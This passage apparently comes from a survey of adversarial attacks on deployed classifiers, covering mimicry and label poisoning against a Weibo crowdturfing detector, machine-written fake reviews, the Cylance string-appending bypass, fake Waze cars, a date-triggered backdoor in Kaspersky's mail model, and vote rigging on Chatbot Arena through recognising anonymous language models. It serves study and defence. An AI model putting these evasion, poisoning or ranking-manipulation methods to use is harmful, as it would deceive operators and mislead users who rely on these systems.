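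The attack was not designed for SHIELD, which analyses events as text rather than learning from a graph. Sun and colleagues also added the fake events to an existing log, so the test does not show that an intruder could produce them on a running computer without disrupting the intrusion. An adaptive attacker might instead choose file names and commands that mislead the language model, since both are part of its input. In the original exercise, the red team had renamed its attack tool "vUgefal", which was enough for it to evade the language models when Sun and colleagues tested them without the rest of SHIELD.

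## One detector attacked in both ways: the Weibo study

Most of the experiments so far test either poisoning or mimicry, on different data and classifiers, so their results are hard to compare. In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues tried both on the same detector, which identifies people who post and follow for pay on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter.

### Labels from the attackers' own records

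Crowdturfing sites work like ordinary marketplaces for small jobs. A customer posts a campaign and pays the site, and workers carry out the tasks from their accounts on the target network. In most Weibo campaigns, workers had to either follow the customer's account, to make it look popular, or repost spam. Customers often insisted on established accounts with real friends.

Two of the largest sites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, made their records public to attract new workers. The records showed which Weibo account had completed each task, so Wang and colleagues used them as training labels. The records covered about three years, up to March 2013, and listed 20,416 campaigns, just over a million tasks and 34,505 Weibo accounts. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of these accounts, so Wang and colleagues trained the detector on the other 28,947. For comparison, they collected 371,588 active accounts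 that did not appear in the records, though some of the owners may have worked for pay elsewhere.

The sites' administrators controlled these labels, so an administrator who wanted to protect the workers could add innocent accounts to the list.

### What gave the workers away

Paid workers had ordinary-looking profiles. Most had more followers than accounts they followed, and over three quarters of the accounts had been active for at least a year. Their behaviour distinguished them more clearly from normal users. For 80 percent of workers, fewer than one post in five received a comment, while 70 percent of normal users exceeded that rate. Workers sent only 10 percent of their posts from mobile devices, compared with 36 to 46 percent for normal users, partly because they needed a web browser to collect tasks and payment. They also posted in bursts and at more regular intervals. Some already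 used a simple form of mimicry, with software that published harmless posts on popular topics between the paid ones.

The detector used 35 features: nine from the profile, eight about comments and reposts, five about the software used for posting, twelve about bursts and one about regularity. Wang and colleagues attacked the four most accurate types of classifier, which were a random forest, a single decision tree and two support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places a boundary between the classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. One SVM shaped its boundary with a polynomial function and the other with a radial one.

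Without an attack, the random forest was right about 95 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of normal users and missed 3.4 percent of workers. Workers who had completed more than 100 tasks were easier to find, and a forest trained on them reached 99 percent accuracy. These workers made up 8.9 percent of all workers but did 90 percent of the tasks.

These tests contained at least one worker for every ten normal users. In a network with one busy worker per 1,000 normal accounts, a false positive rate of 1.2 percent would mean about 12 wrong flags for each correct one. With a stricter threshold, the forest still caught 92 percent of busy workers at a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, so about half or more of its flags would be correct in such a network.

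### Copying the typical user

In the mimicry attack, a worker picks some features and changes their values to the median for normal users. Changing fewer is better, because a worker who behaves like everyone else gets less paid work done. Wang and colleagues simulated this by replacing numbers in the workers' records after training the classifiers:

| How the worker picks features | Features changed | Workers who escaped |
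|---|---|---|
| Best choice for each worker | 1 | 20–50%, depending on the classifier |
| Best choice for each worker | 5 | 99% |
| Best single choice for all workers | 15 | 99% |
| Largest difference in rank from normal users | 15 | up to 98% |
| Largest difference in value from normal users | 15 | up to 91% |
| At random | 15 | under 40% |

Workers could hardly find the best combination of features in practice. There are about 384,000 ways to choose up to five of 35 features, and Wang and colleagues found the best one by trying combinations on the trained classifier. A worker without a copy of the classifier would have to create huge numbers of accounts and wait to see which ones Weibo banned.

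The attacks based on differences need only the list of features and some knowledge of normal users. They measure the difference in two ways:

- difference in value = |worker's value − normal median| ÷ (highest normal value − lowest normal value)
- difference in rank = |worker's percentile among normal users − 50| ÷ 100

Suppose normal users have between 50 and a million followers, with a median of 300, and a worker has 3,000, which is more than 95 percent of normal users have. The difference in value between the worker and the median, divided by the range, is only 0.003, because a few celebrities make the range so wide. The difference in rank is 0.45, so a worker who used rank would change the follower count early.

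The polynomial SVM was the easiest classifier to evade with either measure. The two tree-based classifiers were harder to evade, although choosing by rank worked better against them than choosing by value. It is less clear which type does best against an attacker with full knowledge, because Wang and colleagues call the random forest the most robust in one passage and say in another that SVMs generally did better.

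Workers don't need a very precise picture of how normal users behave. A random sample of about 370 accounts, or 0.1 percent of the active ones, was enough to estimate the medians accurately, and even large errors in the estimates made little difference. Knowing which features to change mattered much more.

### Adding innocent accounts to the list of workers

For the poisoning attack, Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on 14,000 accounts labelled "worker" and 14,000 labelled "normal". They replaced some of the worker accounts with normal ones, up to nearly one mislabelled account for each real worker.

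With randomly picked false accounts, the polynomial SVM's false positive rate rose by less than 5 percentage points even at the highest dose. The random forest's and the decision tree's rose by more than 10. The share of workers the classifiers missed rose by less than 2 points.

Random poisoning, like other random label errors, has a limited effect because the correct labels still outnumber the false ones. At the highest dose, about 7,000 normal accounts are labeled "worker" and 14,000 are labeled "normal". Decision trees were probably affected more because they divide the data into small groups, and in some of these groups false labels outnumber correct ones by chance.

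An administrator can do more harm by choosing false accounts that share a trait. Wang and colleagues tested this with accounts that received comments on more than half of their posts, and in a separate test with accounts that had fewer than 150 followers. Suppose 30 percent of normal users receive comments on more than half of their posts. The training data then contains about 4,200 such accounts labelled "normal" and 7,000 labelled "worker", so the classifier learns that receiving comments on most posts is a sign of paid work. In the worst case, targeted poisoning raised the error rate by more than 20 percentage points.

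Wang and colleagues did not audit the labels before training. They noted that false entries make it harder for the site's own customers to find qualified workers, and that an operator can dilute these entries by collecting records from several sites.

Poisoning the normal class with workers passed off as normal users made all the classifiers miss more workers, and the random forest missed the fewest. This attack would be difficult on Weibo because the normal examples come from a population of more than 500 million users.

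### Changing how all the workers behave

Administrators can also leave the labels alone and change the workers. They could enforce a delay between tasks to break up bursts, or supply software that makes posts appear to come from a phone. In this simulation, Wang and colleagues gave workers the whole range of normal values for the chosen features, rather than the median, and did so in both the training and the test data. The table shows the effect of disguising the posting software, bursts and regularity together, which account for 18 of the 35 features:

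| Classifier | Normal users wrongly flagged, before and after | Workers missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2% → 5.8% | 3.4% → 4.2% |
| Decision tree | 6.7% → 8.3% | 6.8% → 8.5% |
| Radial SVM | 7.7% → 8.6% | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| Polynomial SVM | 7.9% → 7.7% | 12.1% → 15.2% |

The largest increase in any of these tests was about 4 points, far less than with chosen false accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data still matches the accounts the classifier will later classify. Every label is correct, and the classifier can learn to rely on the features that still differ, whereas false labels teach it a rule that is wrong for those accounts.

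The same reasoning explains why imitation worked much better in the mimicry test, where changing 15 features let up to 98 percent of workers evade detection. That classifier was trained on undisguised workers and was not retrained after they began imitating normal users. Imitation is therefore much less effective against an operator who retrains on current, correctly labelled workers.

Workers could do more damage by also imitating the remaining features, but these are harder to change. A worker needs many followers to be worth hiring, and cannot easily get other people to start real conversations.

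### Are more accurate classifiers more fragile?

Wang and colleagues conclude that classifiers which fit their training data more closely are easier to attack, except for random forests, which are both accurate and robust. Some of the results support the general rule. The single decision tree was more accurate than the SVMs but more vulnerable to random poisoning. Classifiers trained only on the busiest workers were more accurate than those trained on all workers, but easier to evade, because the behaviour they were trained to detect was so extreme that a small change towards normal was enough.

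The exception doesn't hold under random poisoning. The random forest was the most accurate classifier, but its false positive rate, the share of normal users wrongly flagged, rose more than twice as much as the polynomial SVM's. The forest's rate rose from 6.2 percent to over 16 percent, and the SVM's from 7.9 percent to under 13 percent. On this evidence, the SVM is the better choice for an operator who distrusts the list of workers, and the forest is better for one who mainly expects workers to change their behaviour. Four classifiers are too few to establish a general rule, since they differ in more than how closely they fit the data.

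Wang and colleagues also simplified the mimicry attacks by treating features as independent and equally hard to change, but a worker who posts less often will post in fewer bursts too. Attackers who had calculated ideal feature values for PDF files faced the same problem when they had to produce working files. All the data in the Weibo study came from one network, and no real worker tried to evade the detector.

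By late 2013, some sites, including ZhuBaJie, had already begun to restrict access to the records that supplied the study's labels, allowing only verified participants to see them. Wang and colleagues note that an operator can still post tasks as a customer and record which accounts carry them out. Another approach is to stop the tasks before anyone accepts them. Lee (2014), in *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, built a classifier that recognised crowdturfing offers on Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, with 97.35 percent accuracy.

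### Fake reviews without paid writers

Paid workers tend to rush through their tasks, and the resulting bursts of activity help to expose them. A program can post at a natural-looking pace, and it doesn't charge for each review. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, found that sellers on one forum asked an average of $19.60 for a fake review of a business on Yelp.

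They trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews to predict each character from the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls how often the network picks a less likely character, and low values produce repetitive text. A second program then replaces food words in the generated text with ones from reviews of the target restaurant or similar places.

Yao and colleagues tested the results in three ways:

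- A classifier with 77 linguistic features, trained on reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected, caught 58 percent of the machine-written reviews at the highest temperature. Only 18 percent of its flags were right. Flagging reviews at random would have achieved 12 percent.
- A plagiarism check set to flag 5 percent of real reviews let 96 percent of the machine-written ones through.
- People found 16 percent of the most convincing machine-written reviews, and 41 percent of their flags were right. In a second survey, they rated the ones they had taken for real at 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for real reviews.

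The tests covered only the text. Yao and colleagues did not post the reviews on Yelp, where the operator could also check the account's history and internet address.

Their defence compares two neural networks, one trained on machine-written reviews and one on real reviews. For each character, it calculates

ln(probability according to the machine-trained network ÷ probability according to the other).

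It flags the review if the average is above zero. Trained on 120,000 examples of each kind, the new defence achieved an F1 score of 98 at the highest temperature, while the linguistic classifier trained on the same examples scored 55. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the new defence still scored 80.

An attacker can respond by training a larger network that imitates human writing more closely. Yao and colleagues argued that this would take too much computation. Doubling the largest standard network lowered the defence's score by 2.7 percent but made training more than five times as long. Requiring reviews of at least 300 characters raised the score from 80 to 86, because longer texts give the defence more evidence.

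This cost argument no longer holds for review sites, because an attacker can now use a large language model that someone else has trained. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and particularly likely to believe fake negative ones. A defence like Yao and colleagues' may still work against these reviews, but it needs examples of the attacker's output, and an attacker can switch models.

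### Finding most fake reviews but missing those that matter

A detector can catch most fake reviews without preventing much of the damage. Suppose a spammer posts 80 fake reviews from new accounts and 20 from established accounts whose opinions carry more weight. A detector that finds only the reviews from new accounts catches 80 percent of the fake reviews but leaves the most influential ones online.

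Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measured estimated revenue instead. They used a formula from earlier research on Yelp:

revenue = 1 + 0.035 × (business's average rating − average rating on the site) + 0.036 × (average rating from elite reviewers).

Elite reviewers are frequent contributors whom the site singles out. Dou and colleagues did not know which reviewers were elite, so they counted everyone with more than ten reviews as elite. They added simulated fake reviews to three sets of Yelp data and tested five attacks against five detectors. Most of the detectors could find 80 percent of the fake reviews and still barely reduce their estimated effect on revenue.

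The attacker's best choice also depended on the detector. In one dataset, Fraudar, which looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and products, reduced the total effect of one attack to 1.4, but two other attacks still had an effect of 4.9. A spammer who knew that the site used Fraudar would choose one of those two.

Dou and colleagues then let attacker and defender adapt to each other in a game, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for email. After each round, the simulated spammer used the more profitable attacks more often, and the operator gave more weight to the detectors that limited the revenue effect. In later tests, the combination of detectors did better than each single detector on two datasets, but Fraudar alone did better on the third. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer could use an attack other than the five used in training.

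The spammer in these tests could change the features only by adding reviews. That is more realistic than the Weibo study's method of setting each feature separately, but the effect on revenue is still an estimate from a formula.

### Camouflage among connected accounts

Some fraud detectors also use connections, for example between reviews by the same person or between users who rated the same product. A graph neural network combines the features of each account or review with those of its neighbours. This helps if fraudsters are mostly connected to other fraudsters, so fraudsters may try to avoid detection by connecting to honest users.

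In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for such camouflage in recorded data. In 45,954 Yelp reviews, two reviews by the same person had the same label 90 percent of the time. But when they linked reviews of the same business from the same month, only 5 percent of a fake review's neighbours were also fake. They interpreted this as successful camouflage, but it may not be deliberate, because any fake review of a popular restaurant will be linked to many genuine ones from that month.

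Their defence filters the neighbours before combining them. A simple classifier first estimates from each review's features how likely it is to be fake, and the program keeps only the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the review's own. Suppose a fake review has two neighbours with estimates of 0.9 and 18 with estimates of 0.1. The average over all 20 is 0.18, which looks harmless. If the program keeps only the two most similar neighbours, the average is 0.9. During training, the program adjusts the share of neighbours it keeps for each type of connection.

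With 40 percent of the data used for training, this raised the AUC on the Yelp reviews from 0.62 for the best earlier method to 0.76, and on the Amazon accounts from 0.86 to 0.90. No attacker adapted to the defence in these tests. The labels are also uncertain. The Yelp labels came from the company's own filter, and an Amazon user was labelled fraudulent if fewer than 20 percent of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". The Amazon labels therefore come from a crowd, and other users could manipulate them by voting.

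The 2023 paper *Truncated Affinity Maximization* tests imitation more directly, in a way that resembles the Weibo study. It replaced up to 30 percent of the attributes of abnormal accounts or items with the average for normal ones. The detector's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.05 on six datasets, although it started at just 0.56 on one of them, a set of Yelp reviews. The test picked the attributes at random, which was the least effective strategy on Weibo, so a more selective attacker might do better.

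Groups of fraudsters can also add new accounts to change how a detector classifies their existing ones. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated this for fake reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Their program, MonTi, chooses the features and connections of all the new accounts together, so that they reinforce one another. The attacker knows the existing graph and some of the labels but has to develop the attack on a surrogate classifier. MonTi was more effective than earlier attacks of this kind on five graphs of real data. The new accounts were simulated, and a real group would have to produce the chosen features and connections through actual posts, reviews or insurance claims.

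## Deliberate tests on systems in use

A laboratory copy of a classifier usually lacks much of what an attacker would face in practice, such as limits on accounts, additional filters and regular retraining. A test on a live system can include all of these. But outsiders often have to guess how the system works, and they can seldom repeat the test because the operator may change the system at any time. Šrndić and Laskov's attack on the unusually well-documented PDFrate website largely avoided these problems.

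Few tests include every part of a live system. Researchers ran disguised malware against the Cylance antivirus program and sent simulated cars to Waze's own servers. Kaspersky tested its real mail model but poisoned only samples of the data. Studies of vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena used recorded votes to avoid distorting the public ranking.

### Malware that carries text from a video game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how a small Australian security firm got malware past Cylance's antivirus program. The researchers had no help from Cylance, but they could study the program and test as many files as they liked because it runs on the customer's computer. The program logged each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. The researchers also found the function that calculates the score and called it from their own program.

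Cylance's neural network used 7,000 features, many of which depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a file. A second mechanism could overrule the network if a file closely resembled one on a list of exceptions. The researchers considered imitating a listed program, but that would have meant matching thousands of features, some very hard to change. The list included an online game, Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance had also retrained the network to accept the game, and that the game's strings might now count as strong evidence that a file was benign.

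The researchers bought the game, copied the strings from its main program and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Cylance's score for the file rose from −852 to +999. The malware never uses the added text, so it runs as before. The researchers confirmed this for several tools on virtual machines protected by Cylance. PDFrate had a similar weakness because it counted material that PDF readers ignore.

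The researchers added about 60 kilobytes of strings several times over to 384 malicious files, and Cylance's antivirus then classified 88.5 percent of the files as benign. Cylance reported that the attack succeeded 50 percent of the time in its own tests. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, gives Cylance's figure and a reported rate of about 85 percent, but describes no independent test that could settle the difference.

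*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first. Three days later, Cylance distributed a patch that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features to find others.

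On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this. These results are from the 2019 versions and are weak evidence about later ones, which may use a different model.

### Simulated cars on Waze

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of its users' phones. It marks a road as congested when the estimated speed falls below a threshold, so it works like a very simple classifier. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested whether fake cars could make Waze report traffic jams.

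The researchers began with ordinary user accounts and software that imitates a phone, which let them choose any position and speed. They worked on almost empty roads, mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., and watched the surrounding area for real Waze users. They ended two tests because somebody came near.

When no other users were nearby, one slow simulated car could create a jam. The speed threshold for a jam was 40 miles per hour on a highway with a limit of 65, and the results were the same on 18 other roads in the United States and Canada. A jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. False accident reports also stayed on the map for about half an hour. They appeared in Google Maps too, but false congestion did not.

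On a busier road, the simulated cars have to outweigh real ones. Wang and colleagues sent slow and fast groups of their own cars along the same road and worked out a formula that matched the speeds Waze displayed:

displayed speed = (larger group's speed × cars in larger group + average speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) ÷ all cars.

Suppose three fake cars drive at 25 miles per hour and two real ones at 65. The average is 41, just above the highway threshold, but the formula gives 31.4, so Waze shows a jam. Giving the majority extra weight reduces the influence of a few odd readings, but it helps an attacker who can supply the majority.

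The researchers worked out how the app communicates with Waze's servers and replaced each simulated phone with a short program. One server with 2 gigabytes of memory could run 1,000 simulated cars. The researchers made all 1,000 appear to drive slowly along a remote Texas highway, using a single internet address. Waze did not stop them, and the resulting jam stayed on the map for the rest of the hour-long test. The latest version of the app required a text message to confirm a new account, but older versions of the interface still accepted accounts without one.

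### Using physical meetings to expose false devices

Wang and colleagues based their defence on the fact that a simulated car can report any position but cannot pick up a radio signal from a real phone nearby. Waze would tell one phone to broadcast a random WiFi network name, and a second phone would prove it was nearby by sending the name back. In tests with two cars on a highway, this worked 98 percent of the time at distances below 80 metres and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres.

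Waze would record each successful check as a link between two devices. Over time, real drivers would become linked to one another, while false cars would mostly be linked to other false cars. An existing method, SybilRank, could then look for this separation. It starts from a few trusted points, such as public WiFi networks at known addresses, and calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end. To score each device, it divides the probability of a walk ending there by the device's number of links, giving more weight to repeated meetings. Devices with low scores are suspicious.

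The researchers simulated 10,000 drivers and 1,000 false cars. When the attacker used one real phone to meet other drivers and linked all the false cars to it, the AUC stayed above 0.98, even after 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce it to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The defence makes a large attack expensive, but a single real phone can still report false traffic. The simulation relied on a general model of how people meet. Genuine drivers who have not met another user would have no links, so Waze would need a different rule for them.

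Wang and colleagues told the Waze team about their findings through contacts at Google. They had also found that an attacker could track individual users. In April 2016, Waze released a version of the app that sent far less location data and hid the start and end of each trip. Waze said in its documentation that this was to save energy. The changes protect privacy but do not prevent attackers from creating false traffic, and the researchers reported no fix for that.

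### Poisoning Kaspersky's mail model

An operator can test its own system with access that outsiders lack. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes an attack on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email. The delay gives Kaspersky time to write new spam rules and scan the message again.

DeepQuarantine examines the order of a message's technical headers, the name of the mail program and the message's identification code. Its training data comes from customers who have agreed to share it. When Kaspersky's anti-spam engine scans their mail, it sends the headers and its verdict to a central store. The verdict becomes the training label, so no person has to mark messages as spam. Anyone who can email these customers can add examples to the training data.

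An attacker who wants DeepQuarantine to delay a competitor's mail could copy the competitor's style of headers, add an obvious advertisement or a known phishing link, and send the message to Kaspersky's customers. The engine would correctly label it spam. DeepQuarantine receives only the headers, so it would learn to associate the competitor's headers with spam. This is clean-label poisoning, like the spam that Nelson and colleagues used against an expected business bid.

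Kaspersky added artificial headers labeled "spam" to samples of its training and test data, then retrained the model. It did not send any such messages through its service. Once the artificial headers made up more than 5 percent of the data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the chosen company's real mail. If there were 100 million training messages, an attacker would have to send over 5 million, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect.

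A backdoor needed far less poisoned data. Some mail programs include the date in a message's identification code, so Kaspersky gave the poisoned examples the date on which it would release the new model. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data, which would be 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was enough to make the model treat the targeted company's mail from that day as suspicious. Poisoning 1 percent made the attack less precise, because the model then relied mostly on the date and also quarantined more mail from other companies whose codes began with a date.

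Precision and the true positive rate hardly changed in either experiment, so the poisoned model could have passed Kaspersky's routine checks. One likely reason is that the test data contained the same share of poisoned examples, and calling them spam counted as correct. Real mail from one company is also too small a part of the total to affect the averages much.

Kaspersky considered limiting how many training examples come from a small group of senders, but an attacker can spread the messages over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It also considered keeping a carefully checked test set, but this goes out of date. The most successful method was to compare the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in score that would turn one distribution into the other. If 1 percent of legitimate messages move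 from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. Kaspersky judged whether a distance was unusually large by comparing models trained on clean data from different periods.

This check detected both attacks, but it missed a backdoor set for a date one year later. No current message carries that date, so the model behaves normally until then. Securelist recommends auditing the training data for such triggers. A delayed attack is less certain to work, because by the chosen date Kaspersky may have retrained the model on newer mail and discarded the poisoned examples.

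### Recognising an anonymous chatbot

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. The ranking has no false positive rate, but it shares a problem with classifiers trained on crowd labels, since an attacker can supply votes that look like honest opinions. The site scores the models with the same kind of formula used for the reward models described earlier, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes.

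An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family over 90 percent of the time. Arena already discarded votes when an answer named the model, so they also developed a less obvious method. They collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, such as mathematics problems or questions in Chinese, the classifier could tell most target models from the others with over 95 percent accuracy.

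Recognition also worked on answers from the real site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart and tested it on answers from three of them on Arena. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers, including answers to prompts it had not been trained on. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a small language model to recognise newer systems. Given two answers to an Arena prompt, one of them from the target model, it picked the target's answer 91 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and every time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

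### How many votes move a rank

The researchers simulated the votes themselves on copies of the ranking. An attacker who votes only when the target appears has to request many comparisons for each useful one. Cho and Kim's attacker also voted against the three leading models:

| Simulation | Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
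| Huang and colleagues | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Cho and Kim | 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |
| Cho and Kim | 45th to 1st | 8,871 | 64,700 |

The two studies are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues used about 1.7 million recorded votes and Cho and Kim about 140,000, so a false vote had more influence in the second simulation. Cho and Kim warn against reading their figures as estimates of what an attack on the live site would require. In their simulation, an attacker needed 45,800 comparisons to move a model from fifth to first place by voting for it. Voting against the leaders as well reduced this to 22,200 but nearly doubled the number of false votes.

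An attacker can also use comparisons in which neither the target nor a leading rival appears. If the target has often beaten model A, a false vote for A over model B raises A's score, which makes the target's past wins against A count for more. Min and colleagues used this effect by calculating, for each comparison, which vote would most help the target against the model one place above it. With 20,000 false votes and perfect recognition, their targets rose by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only to promote the target directly. In one test, a model in 92nd place rose five places without appearing in any of the new comparisons.

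A new model's rank is probably easier to change because the model has few votes. The site's rules, published in September 2025 under the name LMArena, allowed a model to enter the ranking after as few as 1,000 votes. The site also showed models more often when their scores were uncertain, so an attacker would encounter a new one sooner. Scores at the top of the ranking can be close even without an attack. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 0.003 percent of the votes displaced the leading model.

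### Controls on voting

Both 2025 research teams warned Arena before publishing. The site already had bot protection, request limits and a system for detecting malicious users. Arena worked with Huang and colleagues on further measures and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. At the time, its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has entries from October 2026, so the ranking is still in use. The simulations cannot show how well its current controls work.

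Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack as

(accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the recognition program.

Without any controls, the attack would cost an estimated $440 or so, nearly all of it for the recognition program. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new program for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 comparisons in the table would then cost about $450,000. But the higher figure assumes that recognition works only on prompts the attacker has prepared, and the later classifiers also worked on new ones.

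Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. Huang and colleagues' test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but missed those who mimicked ordinary voters by following the public ranking in these cases. To catch these attackers, the site could publish slightly altered scores and look for voters who follow the errors. Larger alterations make attackers easier to catch but make the published ranking less accurate.

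Min and colleagues found that their attacker could avoid most detection by casting about 20 percent normal votes, which reduced the target's gain in rank by less than 15 percent. They then tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70 percent predicted chance of winning, but their two main attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. This rule would also discard many honest votes, because a model with a 75 percent chance of winning should still lose a quarter of its comparisons.

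## Manipulation recorded outside the laboratory

Researchers who attack a live system know what they did and can report what happened. When somebody else attacks, the operator often cannot identify the attacker and decides how much to publish. Few of the known cases therefore come with all the facts needed to judge them:

| Case | Who reported it | Was it deliberate? | Did a classifier's output change? | What fixed it |
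|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" reports at Gmail, 2017–18 | The operator | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, though the operator lists general defences |
| False "not spam" votes at a large webmail provider, 2011 | Researchers with the provider's data | Yes | Yes, according to the researchers | They propose a way to find the accounts |
| Hidden lists of reputable domains in email to Gmail users | The operator | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
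| Mass reporting of Vietnamese activists, 2021 | The operator | Yes | Unknown | Removal of the network |
| Mass reporting of Bolivian opposition figures, 2023 | The operator | Yes | Unknown | Removal of the network |
| Reports against a Chinese dissident on X, 2025 | Another company, from an attacker's own claims | Yes, if the claims are true | X restricted the account, but the cause is unclear | Unknown |
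| Altered game and chat programs at Kaspersky, 2012 | The operator | Yes, culprit unknown | Yes | New detection algorithms |
| Altered printer software at Microsoft, 2013 | The operator | Yes, culprit unknown | Yes | Corrections within eight hours, then changes to the system |
| Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal | A researcher at McAfee | Unclear | Several products flagged the files | Unknown |

Years refer to the attack, or to the report where the date of the attack is uncertain. Only the Kaspersky and Microsoft cases involved both a deliberate attack and a change in output that the operator confirmed.

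### False votes on spam

Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that the attacks took place and were deliberate, since honest users have no reason to report so much spam as legitimate. But he calls them attempts and does not state whether more spam reached inboxes.

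According to *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, Google counted the spam and other mail from each internet address and domain, using automatic classification and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail calculated each sender's reputation from these counts and sent mail from senders with very low reputations straight to the spam folder. A spammer could therefore gain by casting false "Not Spam" votes. If a new address sends 1,000 messages, 50 recipients report them as spam, and 200 accounts under the spammer's control vote "not spam", four fifths of the votes are in the spammer's favour.

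Google also had trouble with honest users, because most of them rarely report anything. Suppose 1,000 people find a new kind of spam in their inboxes and 400 report it. If the operator treats the unreported messages as good mail, the training data contains 400 copies labelled "spam" and 600 labelled "good", and the classifier learns that such messages are probably legitimate. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to avoid this when they picked training messages. Their paper is evidence of the weakness, but they do not mention false reports by spammers. The evidence that spammers later tried to exploit the weakness comes from Bursztein's account.

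The best evidence of scale comes from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over many users' accounts and used programs to vote "not spam" on spam those accounts received. According to the study, these votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer.

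Ramachandran and colleagues developed a method that groups accounts by their voting behaviour. It identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 170,000 users at a provider with 100 million honest users. An operator could limit the harm by ignoring the votes of suspicious accounts instead of closing the accounts.

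### Limits on reporters and checks on retrained filters

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large share of the training data. An operator can cap the number of examples per user or give each further example from the same user less weight. In the earlier spam filter example, the spammer needed 150 false reports. If the spammer has only ten accounts and sends 15 reports from each, and each report counts half as much as the previous one from that account, the 150 reports together count about as much as 20 full-weight reports. "Prize" still scores 2.4 and the whole email 4.4, so the filter flags it.

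A spammer with 150 accounts would still succeed, because each account needs to report only once. Bursztein says the widespread use of such rate limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. Meta (2026) reported finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep in stock until they were older. Older accounts are useful to an attacker if the operator trusts new ones less.

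The other defences apply after retraining. In a dark launch, the operator runs the new classifier on live traffic without acting on its decisions and compares them with the current classifier's. The operator can also test the new classifier on a small share of traffic or on past data. Bursztein also recommends a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content, which a new classifier must classify correctly before release.

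An operator who only compares each version of the filter with the previous one could miss a slow attack. Suppose the operator rejects any new version that changes a message's score by more than one point. A spammer who lowers the score of the winner-and-prize email by half a point at each retraining brings it from 6 to 2.5 in seven rounds, and the filter then delivers the email. A golden dataset containing similar spam would reveal the drift, but such test sets go out of date, as Kaspersky noted about its own mail filter.

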